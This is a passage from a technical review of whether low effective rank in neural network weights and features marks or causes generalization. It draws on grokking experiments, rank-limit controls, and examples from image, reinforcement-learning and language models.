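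Results with a different loss only partly support this explanation. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same network with cross-entropy, its output count was still about 120 just after the grokking onset and fell to 81 or 70 by the end of training, depending on the learning rate. At three strengths of weight decay, the output count ended within three directions of the effective rank, which suggests that the late fall came from the growth of the strongest directions. The output count avoids the problem with margins, but it is relative to the total output, so it can still fall when some directions outgrow the rest.

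### Crystallization in the transformer

In the transformer, the output count falls as the network learns to generalize. Each of the four matrices tested needs 27 to 53 directions three thousand steps before the onset, 11 to 17 at the onset, and 8 to 13 by the end of training. Mehendale and Chopra call this fall *subspace crystallization*. The final accuracy counts are also between 8 and 13, so large margins don't explain why the solution looks compact.

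The seven transformers that never grokked also narrow, but much less. At the end of training they have the following output counts, compared with grokked networks 3,000 steps after their onset:

| Matrix | Never grokked | Grokked |
|---|---|---|
| Into the 512-number stage | 26–37 | 14 |
| Out of the 512-number stage | 48–69 | 9 |
| Unembedding | 53–83 | 9 |

For the matrix leading into the 512-number stage, the count based on the sum of squares separated the groups well, but the output count can differ between them by less than twofold. For the other two matrices, the output count differs at least fivefold. Even so, a network that has mostly memorized can keep its outputs with 26 of 128 directions in one matrix. A low output count shows that the network's function depends on few directions, but connecting this with a rule requires a comparison with memorizing networks.

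### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used two losses to date circuit formation and cleanup, and these can also help identify what the network loses as its effective rank falls. The *restricted loss* is computed from only the key frequencies in the outputs, and the *excluded loss* is computed with those frequencies removed. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so a network that relies on them should have a low excluded loss on its training pairs. A high excluded loss means that the other frequencies no longer supply the training answers.

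In their main run, memorization lasted until about step 1,400, the Fourier circuit formed between then and about step 9,400, and cleanup continued until step 14,000. Calculating either loss requires the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can use the losses to date events only after training, and only for tasks whose algorithm is known.

Mehendale and Chopra computed similar losses by splitting the outputs into waves over the candidate answers. These are averages over their 29 grokked transformers:

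| Steps from onset | Test accuracy | Output count, into the 512-number stage | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 16% | 28 | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| −500 | 82% | 18 | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 0 | 97% | 16 | 0.12 | 16.2 |
| +3,000 | 100% | 14 | 0.12 | 18.4 |

Mehendale and Chopra link the narrowing to the removal of memorizing components because the excluded loss rises as the output counts fall. This is plausible, but the excluded loss is not a clean measure of removal. If the stored answers faded to nothing, the remaining outputs would all be equal and the loss would be about 4.6. A loss of 16 means the remaining outputs strongly favour wrong answers. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the excluded loss also rose while the circuit was forming and had levelled off by the cleanup. The timing is good evidence that the network stops relying on stored answers as its outputs narrow to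 fewer directions, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

### When truncation fails

A network's weights can move along only a few main directions during training and still be hard to truncate. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on two or three arithmetic tasks modulo 97 at once, with a shared body and a separate readout for each task. Xu recorded all the weights (more than 300,000) throughout training and found the main directions in which they moved. Each direction changes every matrix at once. Moving the starting weights along 3 to 10 of these directions was enough to reach over 90% accuracy on every task.

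A simple path of this kind doesn't imply low rank. If training added the same growing number to every diagonal entry of a matrix, the path would be a straight line, but the change would have full rank.

Xu then took the change in each matrix from start to finish, kept the 64 strongest of its 128 singular directions and added the starting weights back. Accuracy fell to about 1%, which is chance. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) tested 15 combinations of network size and weight decay on three tasks, truncating all the matrices of the shared body together. With 64 directions kept in each matrix, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%, and strong weight decay lowered it. In the smallest network, accuracy was 67% with a decay of 0.1 and 3.5% with a decay of 1.0. Truncating only the readouts to 64 directions kept accuracy above 99%.

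Xu concludes that the learned algorithm occupies the full rank of the matrices. Khanh, in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, considers Xu's result compatible with a low effective rank, because small singular directions can still matter. That is true in general, but Xu's procedure suggests another explanation. It truncates the change in the weights and not the weights themselves. Call the starting matrix R and the final matrix F. The truncated network then uses

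$$R + (F-R)_k = F - \big[(F-R) - (F-R)_k\big].$$

By the time the smallest network grokked, weight decay had shrunk the starting weights, R, to less than a millionth of their size. F therefore contains almost nothing of R, so F − R contains all of R with the opposite sign. Even if F had rank 10, F − R would have full rank, and deleting its weaker half would restore random numbers that training had erased.

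The singular values fit this explanation. In Xu's networks, about half of the directions hold 90% of the squared change and nearly 80% hold 99%, and these fractions depend little on weight decay. They are close to the 51% and 77% for a large square matrix of independent random numbers. Weaker decay probably leaves larger final weights, which the restored noise would disturb less, and this would explain the better results at 0.1. Truncating F directly would settle the question.

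The networks are also fragile in a way unrelated to rank. Xu found that multiplying the whole change by 0.95 or 1.05 reduced accuracy to chance. Xu also truncated every matrix at once, so errors could build up from layer to layer. Mehendale and Chopra truncated one matrix at a time, so their results don't show that a network would still work if all its matrices were truncated together.

### Sufficient and necessary directions

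Truncation shows which directions are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary, because the deleted directions may contain spare copies of the same computation. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) tests sufficiency and necessity separately, using activations instead of weights. It selects directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the outputs are sensitive. These directions are sufficient if keeping only them preserves accuracy, and necessary if removing them reduces accuracy to near chance.

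Schiffman trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and kept training them long after they grokked. The number of sufficient directions stayed about the same, but more had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance. The set that was both sufficient and necessary grew from about 15 directions to 50. The networks kept adding frequencies, eventually approaching all 26 available. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the set stayed compact.

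Schiffman's explanation is that weight decay penalizes squares. If one frequency of size 1 provides enough margin, two similar frequencies of size 1/2 provide the same margin at half the penalty, since 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Weight decay can therefore favour redundancy if the frequencies use nearly separate sets of weights. In such a network, the accuracy count could stay low while the effective rank rose. The output count should reveal the redundancy, because deleting a spare copy changes the outputs even when every answer stays correct.

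### What the results allow one to conclude

| Result of the test | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The strongest directions do no better than random ones | The singular values don't identify what the network uses, so a low rank says little about its solution |
| Accuracy survives truncation, but the outputs change | The answers have room to spare, and a falling accuracy count may only reflect growing margins |
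| The outputs survive truncation to a few directions | The matrix's contribution lies almost entirely in those directions for the inputs tested, whether the network computes or memorizes |
| The output count is far below that of memorizing networks with the same training | The low rank is good evidence of a structured solution |
| The outputs change unless nearly every direction is kept | The function depends on most of the matrix, but the network may still follow a compact rule |
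| Accuracy survives removal of the strongest directions | Other directions can do the same work, so the leading ones are not the whole solution |

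## Testing whether low rank causes generalization

A network's few leading directions may carry its solution even if low rank did nothing to produce that solution. Training may have found the rule first, and the directions the rule didn't need may then have faded, which would make low rank a by-product. A by-product can still be a good marker, since a marker only has to accompany structured solutions more often than memorized ones, but low rank stops being informative once someone imposes it. When Mehendale and Chopra limited the first matrix of their one-hidden-layer network to rank 8, the matrix ended with an effective rank of 8 and the network got 28% of the unseen sums right. Without the limit, the effective rank ended at 89 and the network got 99.9% right.

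If low rank is a cause of generalization, building it into a network should make the network generalize sooner. Researchers have to test this by imposing low rank, because they can't tell from the order of events whether it is a cause. Even if most of the fall in rank comes after generalization begins, an early part of the fall could have helped to start it.

### Why low rank might be a cause

The best argument is based on weight size. While a network fits its training pairs, stored answers and an early form of the rule can both contribute to the correct outputs. Weight decay penalizes both, but with enough training data the rule gives the same margin with smaller weights, because it reuses the same few waves for every pair. Decay gradually makes the network rely more on the rule, and test accuracy jumps once the stored answers no longer interfere. Mehendale and Chopra attribute this account,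 called circuit efficiency, to Varma and colleagues.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* works out when grokking occurs under very weak weight decay. Training first reaches weights that fit the data, much as it would without decay. After a time inversely proportional to the decay strength, the weights start drifting towards the smallest norm possible while still fitting the data. The paper attributes the late jump in test accuracy to this drift. If so, halving the decay should roughly double the delay before the jump.

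Weight decay shrinks weights, which doesn't always lower their rank but often does, and Yunis suggests that this drop in rank pushes a memorizing network to generalize. If that is right, and memorizing needs more directions than the rule does, a network without the extra directions should memorize less easily and learn the rule sooner.

### The factorized control

To limit the rank of an m-by-n matrix throughout training, one can write it as a product with a narrow middle:

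$$W = AB, \qquad A \text{ is } m \times r, \quad B \text{ is } r \times n.$$

Because W is the product AB, its rank can't exceed r, whatever training does to A and B. But gradient descent adjusts A and B instead of W, which also changes how fast each direction of W grows. Mehendale and Chopra therefore compare each rank-limited network with a *factorized control*, which uses the same product but has r large enough to impose no limit. They also scale the starting values of A and B so that the entries of AB vary as much as those of the original matrix.

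The control makes a large difference in the one-hidden-layer network. The table gives averages over three runs for each version of its first matrix.

| First matrix | Grokking onset | Final effective rank | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | step 12,833 | 105 | 100% |
| Product, no limit (r = 128) | step 2,000 | 89 | 99.9% |
| Product, r = 96 | step 2,167 | 63 | 100% |
| Product, r = 64 | step 2,667 | 46 | 100% |
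| Product, r = 32 | step 4,500 | 30 | 99.5% |
| Product, r = 16 | never | 16 | 55% |

Writing the matrix as a product, with no limit on rank, made grokking 7.5 times faster when measured every 50 steps. The speed-up was 7.2-fold for multiplication mod 97 and 8.4-fold for addition mod 113. Limiting the rank to 32 more than doubled the time to grok compared with the factorized control. The rank-32 network still grokked almost three times faster than the network with a single matrix, so comparing only those two would make low rank appear to speed up grokking.

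The speed-up probably comes from how training changes when a matrix is written as a product of two factors. Mehendale and Chopra cite a 2018 paper by Arora, Cohen and Hazan, which shows that in networks without nonlinear steps, this factorization acts like an adaptive learning rate plus a form of momentum. Weight decay on the two factors is too weak in this network to explain the speed-up. In the transformer, where the weight decay setting is 100 times as high, factorizing the matrix leading into the 512-number stage in the same way delays grokking from step 10,500 to step 14,100.

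Low rank also does not explain the factorized control's speed, because the network's effective rank rose while it was learning to generalize. The rank dipped from 93 to 77 in the first few hundred steps, then rose to 106 by the onset of grokking and fell only afterwards.

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* gives another reason to separate the effects of optimization from those of rank. It argues that grokking can arise because gradient descent moves at very different speeds along different singular directions of the gradient. Normalizing the gradient to even out those speeds makes networks grok sooner, without limiting the rank of any matrix.

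### Limiting the transformer

The one-hidden-layer network is a poor test of the prediction because its usual solution uses every direction of the first matrix. The transformer is a better test because its solution needs only about 13 directions of the matrix leading into the 512-number stage and about 8 of the embedding, so a rank limit somewhat above these numbers still lets the transformer represent the rule. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one matrix at a time, with five runs of 25,000 steps per setting. The average onsets include only the runs that grokked.

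| Matrix | Limit | Runs that grokked | Average onset | Average final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the 512-number stage | none (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 | 95.5% |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 | 94.5% |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
| Embedding | none (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
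| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 | 83.1% |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 11.9% |
| | 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 13.7% |

A rank limit of 32 on the matrix leading into the 512-number stage barely changed when grokking began, but it may not have hindered memorizing much, because the transformers that never grokked could keep their outputs with 26 to 37 directions of that matrix. Limits of 24 and 16 are more informative because they are below what those networks used and above what the rule needs. If the prediction were right, grokking should have come sooner under these limits, but it came later and less reliably.

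Limiting the embedding did more harm, with 15 of 20 runs failing to grok within the 25,000 steps of training. Some of these runs may only have been delayed, since the control itself needed 18,050 steps on average. One run succeeded at a limit of 32 and four at 24, which is hard to explain except by chance. The four successes at 24 came earlier on average than those of the control, but that comparison leaves out the fifth run, which failed.

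With five runs per setting, small effects would be hard to detect. The limit of 32 and its control differ by 250 steps, but the standard error of that difference is about 3,100 steps, so the limit could have sped up or slowed down grokking by a few thousand steps undetected. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is "a signature of grokking rather than its cause". Their experiments more firmly support the narrower conclusion that limiting one matrix from the start doesn't make this transformer grok much sooner and often hinders it.

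One possible reason is that learning the rule takes more directions than representing it. A random embedding contains some of every frequency, and training strengthens a few of them. Three thousand steps before the onset, the outputs depend on 27 to 53 directions of each matrix. Limiting a matrix may leave fewer good frequencies for training to strengthen. The limited matrix ended at an effective rank of 8 to 12, as it did in the controls, so the limits seem to have affected the search for a solution more than the solution itself.

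Limiting a matrix's rank from the first step also doesn't reproduce the proposed mechanism, in which weight decay removes stored answers after the network has memorized them. A closer test would lower the rank only once the network fits its training pairs. Researchers would then compare when generalization begins in that run and in one whose weights shrink by the same amount without losing rank.

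### A low-rank network that groks sooner

In *Decomposed Learning*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found a large speed-up from low rank in an experiment that included a factorized control. They trained networks with an embedding, a hidden layer and an output layer on addition mod 97. They wrote each layer's matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and trained the three factors directly. They tested full, half, quarter and eighth rank. The table shows how many epochs (passes through the training data) the networks took to reach their best test accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

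| Share of the table used for training | Ordinary matrices | Factorized, full rank | Half rank | Quarter rank | Eighth rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37,886 | 15,270 | 11,828 | 3,646 | 754 |
| 65% | 15,303 | 4,145 | 3,512 | 548 | 447 |
| 80% | 8,050 | 495 | 720 | 234 | 182 |

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams emphasize the reduction of about 98% from the ordinary network to the one with an eighth of the rank. Part of this reduction comes from the factorization. With 80% of the table, the full-rank product is 16 times faster than the ordinary network, and lowering the rank adds a further factor of only 2.7. With 50%, however, the full-rank product is only 2.5 times faster, and lowering the rank adds a further factor of 20. Factorization alone therefore can't account for the whole reduction, and this result is the strongest evidence here that a low-rank design can speed up generalization.

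However, lowering the rank also reduced the number of parameters from 127,419 to 15,955. Half of the addition table contains about 4,700 answers, which would take about 31,000 bits to store if they were random, or about two bits for each parameter in the smallest network. That network may have had little room to memorize. If so, the rank limit helped for roughly the reason the prediction gives, but a narrower network with equally few parameters might have done just as well.

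The low-rank networks also started with smaller weights, because each kept only the largest singular values of its random starting matrices. At an eighth of the rank, this leaves the hidden layer with about half its original norm. Large starting weights are known to delay generalization, as Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) recount in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, so smaller ones could shorten the delay by themselves. Mehendale and Chopra avoided this problem by matching the variance of the entries.

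The two studies may not contradict each other. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams limited the rank of every matrix in the network, while Mehendale and Chopra limited only one. Even with a rank limit of 16 on the matrix leading into the 512-number stage, the transformer keeps about three quarters of its parameters, so it could still memorize with its other matrices. Weight decay also differed. The transformer's setting of 1.0 already removes memorized answers fairly quickly, but at the other study's 0.01 a network may keep them much longer, so a rank limit that discourages memorizing has more room to help. Limiting the rank of all the transformer's matrices at once, at several strengths of weight decay, would test this explanation.

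### Penalties on the nuclear norm

A penalty is less strict than a limit, because a direction can remain if it reduces the training loss enough. Mehendale and Chopra left the first matrix of their one-hidden-layer network unfactorized and added λ times its nuclear norm to the loss. With λ = 10⁻⁷, the effective rank at step 11,500 was 79, compared with 116 without the penalty. Grokking occurred later, at step 16,200 instead of 12,700. Penalties of 3 × 10⁻⁸ or less hardly changed when grokking began, and a penalty of 3 × 10⁻⁷ prevented learning.

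The penalty compressed the matrix well before grokking and delayed grokking. But it worked against a solution that normally uses most of the matrix, and the effective rank rose back to 101 by the end of training. The result shows that low rank isn't helpful in general, though it tells us less about tasks and networks whose solutions have low rank.

Notsawo and colleagues studied the opposite case, matrix completion in which the correct answer has low rank. They revealed 70 of the 100 entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 2. Such a matrix has 36 free numbers, so 70 entries can be enough to determine it. They used gradient descent with a learning rate α of 0.1 and a nuclear-norm penalty of strength β = 10⁻⁴.

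The matrix first fitted the known entries, while the hidden ones were still wrong. After that, the gradient of the error was tiny, and the penalty caused most of the further change. The penalty shrinks the unwanted part of each singular value by about αβ per step, here 0.00001, so an excess of 0.5 takes about 50,000 steps to disappear. The smallest singular values reached zero first. Once only the directions of the true matrix remained, the hidden entries were correct too.

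Notsawo and colleagues proved that the delay is proportional to 1/(αβ) under certain conditions. They also proved that ordinary weight decay on the unfactorized matrix cannot replace the nuclear norm when there are fewer measurements than entries. Weight decay can make the test error drop suddenly, but training does not recover the correct matrix. In this task, pressure towards low rank causes generalization because the hidden entries follow from the known ones only if the matrix has low rank. The theorem about the delay therefore applies to generalization only if the penalty favours solutions that generalize.

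For modular addition, this condition is harder to check. Notsawo and colleagues trained a small ReLU network with an embedding layer on 40% of the sums mod 97. It generalized sooner with a stronger nuclear-norm penalty, but also with stronger weight decay or a stronger penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which favours many zero weights rather than low rank. Any of the three could move the network away from its memorized solution, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of low rank.

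Notsawo and colleagues also asked a different question from Mehendale and Chopra. They varied the strength of the penalty that was supposed to end memorization. Mehendale and Chopra added a penalty to a network that groks at about step 12,700 even with no weight decay, so the penalty was not needed for generalization. The networks differ too. Those with an embedding tend to settle on a few frequencies, as McCracken and colleagues found, which makes a preference for low rank less likely to conflict with the rule.

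### Low-Rank Decay

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026), a preliminary draft, applies a similar penalty to a transformer in which ordinary weight decay may do little. The transformer rescales its queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, so doubling or shrinking the whole query matrix has no effect on the result. Once the network has memorized its training pairs and the gradients have almost vanished, ordinary decay keeps shrinking the matrix without changing what it computes.

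Low-Rank Decay instead subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so the small ones disappear first, as they can under weight decay on a product. If W = UΣVᵀ, then UVᵀ is the same matrix with every singular value set to 1, and each step is

$$W \;\leftarrow\; W - \eta\lambda\,\frac{\|W\|_F}{\|UV^\top\|_F}\,UV^\top,$$

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The fraction gives the step the same length as ordinary decay would have.

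Li trained a two-layer transformer on addition mod 97 with either Low-Rank Decay or ordinary decay. When the model trained on 40% of the addition table, Low-Rank Decay brought test accuracy above 95% within 3,000 steps, while ordinary decay left it below 50%. The gains were clearest with 40% to 60% of the table and intermediate strengths of decay. In the first 500 steps, the stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 under Low-Rank Decay, but only to about 25 under ordinary decay.

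The causal account predicts this kind of result, since rank fell before the model generalized and the two kinds of decay took equally long steps. But the two differed in more than the direction of their steps. Ordinary decay applied to nearly all the weights, including the embedding, while Low-Rank Decay applied only to the attention matrices and the ordinary weights between them. The strongest decay setting was also only 0.05, while 1.0 is common in other grokking experiments with transformers. Ordinary decay did best at the strong end of Li's range, so a stronger setting might have narrowed the gap.

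It is also unclear how much of the fall in rank came from the penalty. With a typical learning rate of 0.001 and the strongest setting, 500 steps would subtract only about 2.5% of the typical singular value. Unless the learning rate was far higher, the gradients must have caused most of the fall, perhaps helped by the penalty. Low rank in query and key matrices is also weak evidence of a rule, because the query matrix of Mehendale and Chopra's transformer was reduced to four directions whether or not the model grokked.

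Li writes that the experiments don't show that the fall in rank causes generalization, and that they need to be repeated with more random seeds and on other tasks. It would also help to test a penalty that takes steps as long as those of the rank-lowering penalty and changes the relative sizes of the singular values without lowering the rank. If it worked as well as the rank-lowering penalty, the benefit would come from changing the matrix after memorization rather than from compressing it.

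### Image classifiers

In an older experiment, Goldblum and colleagues both lowered and raised the rank of networks that already generalized. They took trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and continued training them on CIFAR-10. To lower the rank, they repeatedly replaced the layers' weights with low-rank approximations and retrained. To raise it, they reduced the largest singular values, which made the singular values more equal. Both methods changed their measure of effective rank as intended.

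They did the same with *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The weak attacks in the table can change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its full range, and the strong ones by up to 8/255.

| Training and test | Rank left alone | Rank lowered | Rank raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 94.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
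| Ordinary training, weak attack | 32.0% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 79.4% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial training, strong attack | 35.4% | 33.7% | 35.6% |

Lowering the rank never helped. Raising it reduced accuracy by a point after ordinary training but increased it slightly after adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues were responding in part to Langenberg and colleagues' claim that low-rank networks resist attacks better, and the results for adversarially trained networks contradict that claim. Their broader conclusion, that rank plays little or no role in image classification, is too strong for their own ordinarily trained networks, where raising the rank lowered accuracy under a weak attack by ten points.

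The networks in this experiment had already learned to classify images, so it tested only whether a network needs low rank to keep generalizing, not whether low rank helps it start. Networks don't seem to need low rank to keep generalizing, at least over the range of ranks tested. Galanti and colleagues used batch size to lower rank from the start of training, and they also called the effect of rank on generalization marginal.

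A training method can improve accuracy and lower rank without the lower rank causing the improvement. *Sharpness-aware minimization* looks for weights at which the loss stays low when they are changed slightly, and it often improves accuracy on new images. Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) that it also lowers the rank of the features in several kinds of network. In a simple two-layer network, much of the reduction came from hidden units that stopped responding to any input. Because the method changes both the sharpness of the loss and the rank, the better accuracy could come from either. Showing that rank is responsible would require lowering it by the same amount in some other way and getting the same improvement.

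## Reading rank in image, control and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learn arithmetic, and researchers can work out what rank the arithmetic requires. Nobody has worked out the rank required for classifying photographs, playing video games or continuing a text, and these tasks may have no single compact rule. Rank often falls during training on these tasks too, but the networks don't always improve when it does.

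### Four ordinary networks

Yunis and colleagues tracked the weights of four networks trained with mostly standard settings. VGG-16 classified CIFAR-10 photographs, a UNet generated handwritten digits, an LSTM transcribed speech, and a 12-layer transformer predicted Wikipedia text. In all four, the large singular values grew fastest and the effective rank of nearly every weight matrix fell.

None of the four networks had a sudden drop in rank and test error like the one in grokking. The sharpest changes in rank were in VGG-16, and Yunis attributes them to the training schedule, which cut the learning rate tenfold at three points. Without knowing the schedule, a reader could easily mistake one of these changes for a sign that VGG-16 had just learned a rule.

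Yunis and colleagues also deleted half of the singular directions from every matrix except the last, at many points in training and without retraining. This is a harder test than truncating one matrix at a time. Networks that kept the half with the larger singular values had a loss close to that of the intact network, on both training and new data, while those that kept the other half did much worse.

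But half of the directions can still mean 384 per matrix in the language model, whose vectors have 768 entries, while the transformer that learned addition needed 8 to 13. In a large square random matrix, the stronger half of the directions already holds about 90% of the sum of squares, so a matrix can pass this test without being very compressed.

Yunis later examined larger language models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found similar changes in the singular values of a middle layer. The share of singular values that became large was somewhat smaller in the 2.8-billion model than in the 410-million one. He also suggests that language modelling may require memorizing rare words, which could make a low-rank solution impossible. His random-label controls covered images and speech but not text, so we don't know how far the language model's rank would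 have fallen if it could only memorize its training examples.

### Image features that need a high rank

Self-supervised image models learn from unlabeled photographs. A common method takes two altered versions of a photograph, such as two crops, and trains the network to give them similar features. The network could do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same features, but those features would be useless. Training methods are designed to prevent this, but the features may still vary along only a few directions, a milder failure called *dimensional collapse*.

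In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used effective rank to detect this failure. They trained 110 models with five self-supervised methods, varying settings such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the weights of different terms in the loss. They computed Roy and Vetterli's effective rank from each model's outputs for 25,600 images. They judged each model's features by training simple classifiers on them for 11 data sets, which included satellite images, car models and species of plants and animals. Within each method, the classifiers were generally more accurate for models with a higher effective rank.

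The relationship was strong enough for effective rank to replace labels when choosing training settings. In nine comparisons on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model with the highest effective rank was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the best model chosen using labels. The largest gap was 1.3 points. Selecting by another measure, based on how quickly the spectrum decays, once led to a model with 36.2% accuracy when the best had 59.7%.

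Linear algebra gives part of the explanation. A linear classifier multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant, so its scores can't vary along more directions than the features do. With C equally common classes, the correct labels vary equally along C − 1 directions. Features that span R directions can therefore account for at most

$$\frac{R}{C-1}$$

of the variation in the labels, or about 10% for 100 directions and 1,000 classes. Accuracy can be much higher than this, because only the largest score has to be right. The readout that placed 97 answers on a circle needed just two directions, though its margins were tiny. Once R reaches C − 1, a higher rank no longer raises the limit.

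Garrido and colleagues call high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance. With one method, the best model for recognizing cars did not have the highest rank, and a few failed models had full rank. They advise using rank only to compare runs of the same method, since methods differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

High rank is useful in an image model because nobody has specified its later tasks. If the model discards a direction, it may lose the one that separates two species of bird. By contrast, a network that only has to add modulo 97 can discard everything except a few sine and cosine waves.

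### Collapse in reinforcement learning

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a more damaging kind of collapse in networks that learn to act. These networks estimate the value of each possible action, which is the total reward expected to follow it, with later rewards counting for less. They learn by *bootstrapping*, in which the training target is the immediate reward plus the network's own earlier estimate for the next situation.

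The effective rank of the last hidden layer's features is measured here as the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the total. In one set of experiments, networks learned from recorded experience of Atari video games, simulated robots and a small grid world. After an initial period, this rank fell, and performance generally fell with it. On Atari, the rank often ended between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Training on four times as much recorded play didn't prevent the fall.

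Further experiments identified bootstrapping as the main cause. Rank did not collapse when the networks learned from the actual rewards that followed each action, but it did with bootstrapped targets, even when the researchers restarted the network from random weights for every round of fitting. In the grid world, where the exact values can be calculated, a network trained on those values also kept a much higher rank.

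Kumar and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each round passes on part of the previous estimate, with a different fraction for each direction. If a direction keeps a fraction s per round, its total weight after many rounds is

$$1 + s + s^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Two directions with fractions of 0.95 and 0.5 both start with a weight of 1 and end with weights of 20 and 2, respectively. The effective rank of the pair falls from 2 to 1.36, although no rule has been discovered.

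On the grid world, the researchers also checked whether a linear readout of the features could still fit the true values. Its error rose as rank fell, so the network was losing distinctions the task required. Collapse is a third cause of low rank, alongside compact algorithms and the general tendency of training to lower rank. Rank alone can't distinguish these causes, but a readout test can show whether the features still contain the information the task needs.

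A singular-value penalty that counteracted the collapse improved performance on Atari. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested on a larger scale whether higher rank makes better agents. When they varied little more than the learning rate of one algorithm, agents with higher feature rank scored higher on Atari. When they included more kinds of model and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features played as well as the best agents in the narrower comparison, and some with high rank played badly.

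The activation function made a large difference. The table shows how much higher agents with above-median rank scored than agents with below-median rank, on a normalized scale, in 256 training configurations across two games. Tanh is a smooth function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1.

| Game | ReLU networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gravitar | 1.15 | 0.19 |

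ReLU units can "die", meaning they output zero for every input and so contribute nothing to the features. Gulcehre and colleagues link the worst collapses to large numbers of dead units. Tanh units don't die in this way, and switching to them raised the final rank by about 67. In ReLU networks, rank may therefore predict performance largely because it reflects how many units still work.

In long runs, the rank of an agent's ReLU network could collapse twice. It fell to a single digit within a few updates, without harming performance, and then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. Much later it sometimes collapsed again, often to 1, and performance often collapsed too. A network with a rank of 5 could therefore have barely begun to learn or have broken down. After a fixed number of steps, very low learning rates gave low ranks for the first reason, and very high ones for the second.

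### Expansion and compression in language models

The features of language models also gain and lose rank during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured checkpoints of two model families, Pythia and OLMo. They ran thousands of text samples through each checkpoint and computed the effective rank of the final layer's activations at the last token. They computed it from the covariance matrix, which gives lower values than the activation matrix itself.

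The rank first collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up and the models were producing repetitive text. It then rose two- to threefold before falling again. Training loss fell almost steadily throughout, so it did not reveal these changes. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression later.

Li and colleagues compared these phases with how well the models had memorized short word sequences. They used a lookup program that finds the longest match in the training corpus for the text so far and predicts whatever followed it there. On the quiz questions in TriviaQA, 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long. The Pythia models' probabilities agreed more and more with the program's as rank rose. Agreement peaked near the end of the expansion, then levelled off or declined slightly. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came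 afterwards, while rank was falling.

The order resembles grokking, with high rank during memorization and lower rank as performance improves. But a quiz answer is usually a stored fact, and no compact rule can determine who wrote a novel. Li and colleagues interpret the improvement as the models getting better at using longer stretches of context to retrieve facts, which may have happened without a rule replacing the stored answers. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

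They also deleted directions from the features and tested the models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. The table shows accuracy for two of the six models.

| Features kept | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| Only the 10 strongest directions | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| Only the 50 strongest directions | 31.8% | 30.8% |
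| All except the 10 strongest | 84.9% | 96.6% |
| All except the 50 strongest | 83.5% | 97.0% |

The models were close to guessing when only the strongest directions were kept, and they lost almost no accuracy when those directions were removed. The transformer that learned addition showed the opposite pattern when truncated. The language models are more like the 2-by-2 example in which the next layer did not use the strongest direction. A fall in the effective rank of these features shows that their variance has become more concentrated, but the SciQ answers do not depend on the directions where it is concentrated.

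Li and colleagues found that rank changed again after the main phase of training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose while the model learned to imitate example answers and then to favour the answers people preferred. The researchers suspect that the first of these stages involves memorizing the examples. Rank then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as the range of the model's solutions narrowed. After this last stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256.

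Effective rank can also fall when a model forgets. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a language model was trained further on time series. The effective rank of its activations on text fell from about 165 to 25, and its predictions of text got worse. On time series, the average rank fell only moderately, and rank rose in the middle layers. Measuring rank on only one kind of input would have been misleading.

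### A peak in the middle layers

Rank can also vary from layer to layer in a trained model. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used distances between neighbouring points to estimate the activations' *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them locally.

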